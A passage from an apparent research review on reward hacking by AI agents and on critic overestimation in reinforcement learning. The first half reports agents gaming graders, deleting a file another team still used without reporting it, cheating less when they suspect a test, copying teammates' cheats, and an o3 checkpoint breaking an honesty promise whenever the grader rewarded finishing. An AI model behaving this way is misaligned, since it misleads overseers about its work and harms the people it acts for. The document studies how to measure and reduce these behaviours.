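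However, the detector depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning, it caught only 9% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate. A new detector trained without reasoning caught 23%, so the agents' commands contain some evidence of hacking, but much less than their reasoning does. Belenky and colleagues also warn that the detector is not robust to deliberate disguise and that its data come from only three agent models. Every hack in the data came from an agent that had been told to cheat, and hacks that arise without such an instruction may look different.

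Labels would be more reliable if the task recorded hacks automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. No judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour, but the method can only detect the use of planted loopholes.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it interferes with whatever assigns the score, meets a goal by a route that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build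 files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
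| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

The less often an agent cheats, the more of a reviewer's time goes to a detector's false alarms. Belenky and colleagues' detector caught 83% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. At those rates, in 10,000 runs with a cheating rate of 0.8%, it would catch 66 of the 80 hacks and raise 496 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. With a cheating rate of 62.8%, 97% of the alarms would be real.

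The rates also depend on the scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same rate in the tracker, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different, unfinished benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one scenario designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one scenario. But if a model cheats less when it has reason to think someone is testing it, a low rate on a recognisable test will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

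Seeing other agents cheat can also make an agent more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. The cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far lower than the rate in a team.

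### Separating what the grader wants from what the user wants

Suppose two models both write a correct program to compute a median. One is trying to give the user working code, while the other is trying to satisfy the grader and expects thorough tests. Both pass the hidden cases, close the same bug reports and take similar steps. Ordinary scores cannot distinguish these aims, because the same code satisfies both the grader and the user. The difference would appear only on tasks where what passes the grader differs from what the user wants.

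Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers coding style A and users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. The two styles, such as single and double quotation marks, were equally correct. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how often each used style A.

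| What the model follows | Grader prefers A, users prefer B | Grader prefers B, users prefer A | Difference in use of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Mostly A | Mostly B | Positive |
| The users | Mostly B | Mostly A | Negative |
| Neither | Its usual mix | Its usual mix | About zero |

The model has to believe that the grader and the users prefer different things. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about only one of them, and the result was ambiguous, because a model that learns that the grader likes style A may conclude that users like it too and adopt it to please them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

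To check the method, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. In other versions, trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

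The most striking result came from o3. Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference |
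|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned either belief. It mostly stopped doing so once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that the company's leadership wanted the job finished. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought would earn reward. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's style also tended to grow during training, while choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

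The documents could have influenced the models in other ways. Both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Højmark and colleagues matched the amount and style of text about each party, but they can't rule out another difference between the two sets. They also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

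A model that follows the grader may still do a task properly when the grader checks the right things, so this test cannot show that a particular answer is a hack. Running the median program on new lists would be quicker and more conclusive. The contrasting beliefs are more useful for predicting what a model will do where the grader is wrong or absent, since good scores on well-graded tasks are little evidence of that.

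## Does correcting overestimation make policies better?

If a critic's errors cause bad policies, reducing those errors should raise the actual return, so every remedy for overestimation also tests whether overestimation was the problem. Some corrections turn useless policies into good ones, while others change the critic's predictions without improving the policy. Remedies also change what the value gap means, because a method that deliberately lowers predictions can turn a positive gap negative without changing what the policy does.

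### Taking the lower of two critics

Q-learning overestimates action values because it uses the same estimates to select the next action and to value it. *Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two critics and uses one to value the action that the other rates highest. Suppose a state has ten equally good actions and the critics' errors are independent and standard normal. The first critic's estimate for its highest-rated action is 1.54 too high on average, but the second critic's estimate for that action is correct on average.

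Real critics learn from the same data, so their errors overlap. Fujimoto and colleagues found that double Q-learning reduced overestimation in actor-critic training without removing it. They also point out that the second critic will sometimes give an even higher value than the first. Their own method, *clipped double Q-learning*, trains both critics on the lower of the two predictions:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\}$$

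The minimum has a bias of its own. For two errors $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$\min(e_1,e_2) = \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} - \frac{|e_1-e_2|}{2}.$$

If the errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the first part averages zero and the second averages $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the lower prediction is on average about $0.56\sigma$ too low. Bootstrapping compounds this bias like any other, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it could eventually reach about $56\sigma$.

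The bias is usually smaller. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it shrinks to $0.18\sigma$. The policy also prefers overrated actions, which biases the prediction upwards. In the example with ten actions, the two effects nearly cancel, and the lower of the two predictions for the action the first critic rates highest is only 0.05 too low on average.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation much the lesser problem, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. They combined clipping with two other changes in an algorithm called TD3. One updates the actor only half as often as the critics. The other adds a little noise to the next action in the target, which smooths out narrow peaks in the critic's estimates that an actor could exploit. They then removed or replaced the clipping. These are average returns late in training, over ten runs of a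 million steps:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Correcting overestimation by clipping helped on three of the four robots. Without clipping, the return fell by more than 40% on the hopper and the walker and by 80% on Ant, but it rose slightly on HalfCheetah.

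Reducing the bias doesn't always raise the return, though. Double Q-learning removed some of the overestimation, but Hopper's return was no higher than with no correction. The effect of clipping also depends on the rest of the algorithm. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only clipping to their tuned version of DDPG, Ant's return rose from 564 to 3,819, Hopper's barely changed, and HalfCheetah's fell from 8,401 to 6,470.

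Another of their experiments shows the actor's role more directly. They trained critics for the hopper with target networks that changed at different speeds. The critic's values converged at every speed when the policy was fixed, but diverged with fast-changing targets when the policy was also learning from the critic.

### Conservative Q-learning

Offline, taking the lower of two predictions is not enough, as the gaps of millions in the 2020 hopper tests showed. The conservative method that Kumar and colleagues compared there changes the critic's training objective. The critic minimises

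$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $y$ is the usual target. The first term lowers predictions for the policy's actions, the second raises them for recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

For a single decision with plenty of data, setting the slope to zero gives

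$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right).$$

The critic's prediction for an action falls if the policy takes it more often than the behaviour policy did, and rises if the policy takes it less often. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time and the new policy goes right 80% of the time, with true rewards of 10 for right and 2 for left. With $\alpha = 1$, the prediction for right drops to 7 and the prediction for left rises to 2.75. The policy's predicted value is $0.8\times 7 + 0.2\times 2.75 = 6.15$, which is below its true value of 8.4, even though the critic overestimates left.

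Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In every recorded state, the policy's predicted value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee has conditions:

- The data must give every action the policy might take some probability. The toy robot's lunge fails this condition.
- $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh the error from limited data. The required $\alpha$ is higher for states with few records. It also rises as the policy gets *closer* to the behaviour policy, because the penalty then shrinks while the sampling error remains.
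- If the policy is still learning, it must change slowly compared with the critic.

Kumar and colleagues' proofs cover tables of values, linear critics and some idealised neural networks, but they leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

A stricter version, which omits the term that raises predictions for recorded actions, gives a lower bound for each individual action. On the three hopper datasets, it underestimated returns by 23 to 157 points, compared with 7 to 43 for the standard version.

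The method adds its penalty to soft actor-critic, so comparing the two is a fair test of the correction. With the penalty, scores were higher on 17 of 18 simulated-robot datasets, often by a wide margin. On hopper-medium, the score rose from 0.8 to 58.0. Gains were small on data collected by random policies, data that already covers many actions, and the hopper's score on that data fell from 11.3 to 10.8.

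The penalty in conservative Q-learning also keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, so better value estimates can't account for all of the improvement. On hopper-medium-expert, plain imitation with no critic scored 111.9 and conservative Q-learning scored 111.0. On hopper-mixed, where the recordings come from policies of varying quality, imitation scored only 11.8 and conservative Q-learning scored 48.6, so the critic did contribute there.

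Too strong a penalty does harm. In the two-action example, any $\alpha$ above 2.13 reverses a correct ranking by giving left a higher predicted value than right. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) describes the method as highly sensitive to $\alpha$. Kim and Oh replace the one-step target with one that uses longer stretches of each recorded episode, so a milder penalty is enough, and they report good results over a wide range of $\alpha$.

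However, their critic estimates the value of a mixture of the behaviour policy and the learned policy, so its predictions would differ from the learned policy's returns even if the critic were perfect.

### Limits on how far a policy may move

Conservative Q-learning lowered the policy's value in the example by $2.25\alpha$. The factor 2.25 is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, the average of $\pi(a)/\pi_\beta(a) - 1$ over the new policy's actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that their method amounts to maximising return in an environment reconstructed from the data, minus a penalty on this divergence. Lowering the critic's predictions therefore has partly the same effect as restricting the policy.

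Laidlaw and colleagues use the same divergence to deal with errors in the reward. They apply it to *occupancy measures*, which are the policies' discounted visit counts, scaled to add up to 1. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let $g$ and $G$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

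$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the policies' occupancy measures. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. If the policy had to move to a divergence of 5 for the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.43, so the true reward might have fallen.

The bound applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. Calculating it also requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which designers usually can't measure. The bound may never rise above zero, so it doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. The gain $g$ is in *actual* proxy return, so if a designer uses the critic's prediction instead, the critic's errors enter the bound.

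Limiting how much the action probabilities change, as most language-model training does, can fail in long tasks. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and training on the proxy without a limit lowered it to −599 thousand. The best chi-squared limit on action probabilities gave −74.8 thousand, no better than the base policy, while the best limit on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand. In the pandemic simulation, too, only limits on occupancy improved on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each limit using the true reward, so these figures show what well-tuned limits can achieve.

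Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this approach by considering every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, and training the policy for the worst one. A true reward with correlation $r$ consists of $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a part unrelated to it (with both parts scaled to a standard deviation of 1). In the worst case, the policy moves exactly where the unrelated part is lowest, which gives

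$$G \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The $g^2$ accounts for the part of the policy's movement that raised the proxy. In the two examples above, this bound is 0.20 and −0.40, slightly better than the original.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states that the base policy never reached, where neither bound applies. The method estimates the divergence with a neural network that had received too little training. Training the network longer reduced the problem.

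Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's and comparable true returns. The worst-case improvement is partly to be expected, since they trained for the worst case. But in the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also tested the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Over much of that range, their policies' returns were higher on average and varied less.

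### Larger underestimates and better policies

If underestimating less always meant a better policy, one could rank methods by their gaps. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, give a counterexample. Their method predicts several steps ahead with a learned model of the environment and combines these predictions with the critic's, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. It then subtracts a multiple of the remaining uncertainty. They compared it with conservative Q-learning on the hopper:

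| Dataset | Gap, conservative Q-learning | Gap, newer method | Score, conservative Q-learning | Score, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | −61.84 | −55.83 | 58.0 | 102.6 |
| medium-replay | −142.89 | −172.45 | 48.6 | 104.3 |
| medium-expert | −79.67 | −114.39 | 111.0 | 111.6 |

(The scores for conservative Q-learning are the ones that Kumar and colleagues published. Jeong and colleagues' table appears to swap its hopper and walker scores, which makes their lead on medium-expert look larger than it was.)

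On medium-replay, the newer method underestimated returns by 30 points more than the older one, but its policy scored more than twice as high. On medium-expert, it underestimated by 35 points more, and the two policies scored about the same. Some of the difference in underestimation may arise because a better policy has more return to underestimate. Underestimation also varies a great deal between studies. Kumar and colleagues measured only −10.93 for their method on the dataset that corresponds to medium-replay.

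Some pessimism was still necessary. A version of the newer method that used the average estimate, without subtracting anything for uncertainty, failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 datasets.

In online learning, underestimation causes a problem that Fujimoto and colleagues' argument leaves out. Suppose one action is worth 8 and the critic estimates its value correctly, while another is worth 10 but the critic estimates it at 6. Unlike an overestimate, this error can last, because the policy keeps choosing the first action and may never try the second.

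*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* looked for this drawback by shrinking the policy network in soft actor-critic to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights, while leaving the critics unchanged. Returns fell, and they also fell for a full-sized policy trained on a small one's data. The researchers then replaced the lower of the two critics' predictions with their average or with the higher one. This often raised the small policies' returns, and in some tasks they overtook a full-sized policy trained with the lower prediction. Using the average also helped when the researchers hid two thirds of the policy's inputs.

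It is less clear that underestimation was the cause. The study compared the small policies' predicted values with those of the full-sized policy, not with the returns the small policies earned. A worse policy has lower true values, so some of the lower predictions may have been correct. Several ways of regularising the critics also raised the predictions but only slightly improved the returns. The average and the maximum may therefore have helped for some reason other than higher predictions, such as a change in which actions the critics rated highest. The experiments mostly used one algorithm with its default settings.

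### Calibrating the critic against recent returns

A fixed correction can be too weak for one task and too strong for another. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the correction during training by comparing the critic's predictions with the returns that the policy has just collected:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_t \left[R_t - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

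Here $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, $\eta$ is a step size, and raising $\beta$ raises the critic's targets. If recent predictions were too high, $\beta$ falls, which lowers later targets.

They applied this to the method of Kuznetsov and colleagues, in which five critics each predict a range of possible returns and training discards the highest predictions from the target. The best number to discard per critic was none, two or five, depending on the robot, and no single number worked well on all six. The adaptive version performed roughly as well on each robot as the version with the best fixed number. On average, its predictions were closer to the observed returns than those of any fixed version. The number it discarded differed between robots and changed during training.

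In TD3, Dorka and colleagues used $\beta$ to set each critic's target between its own prediction and the lower of the two critics' predictions, which also improved returns. This is probably the best evidence here that reducing bias helps, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same and the correction can move in either direction. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reducing bias, since discarding more predictions can also change how the critic ranks actions.

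Calibration requires fresh returns, so it cannot work offline. $\beta$ is also a single number that controls the correction everywhere, so it doesn't respond to errors that cancel out on average.

The value gap is also a less useful test when the critic has been calibrated. Training has adjusted the critic to make the average gap small, so a small average shows only that the adjustment worked. A tester would learn more by measuring errors within separate groups of states, or by checking whether the critic ranks actions correctly.

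### Negative gaps under pessimistic methods

A pessimistic method can make the gap between predicted and true value negative, and so remove a warning sign, without improving the policy's choice. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 6, and the critic values them at 9 and 14. The policy takes the second action, which is worse, and the gap is +8. If the method subtracts 20 from both predictions, the critic values the actions at −11 and −6. The policy still takes the worse action, but the gap is now −12.

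Methods such as conservative Q-learning lower the critic's values for some actions more than for others. This can fix a wrong ranking or spoil a correct one, as a large $\alpha$ did in the example with left and right. The gap is negative in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the actions that the critic ranks lower and comparing the returns.

If a valid lower bound on a new policy's return is higher than the existing policy's known return, the new policy is better under the specified reward. A strong penalty often makes this test inconclusive. With $\alpha = 1$, the predicted value of the policy that mostly goes right is 6.15, above the behaviour policy's return of 3.6. Raising $\alpha$ to 2.5 lowers the prediction to about 2.8, below the behaviour policy's return, although the new policy is unchanged and its true value is still 8.4.

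Pessimism about returns also does not correct errors in the reward. The reward-hacking policy in the invented table collected 90 points for work worth 20. A pessimistic critic that predicted 60 would have a gap of −30 but would still overstate the value of the work by 40 points. An occupancy limit can help if the base policy behaves acceptably. If the data come from agents that already cheat, staying close to the data preserves the cheating. For example, a policy that stores the answers to visible tests exactly as often as the recorded programs did would incur no penalty under conservative Q-learning.
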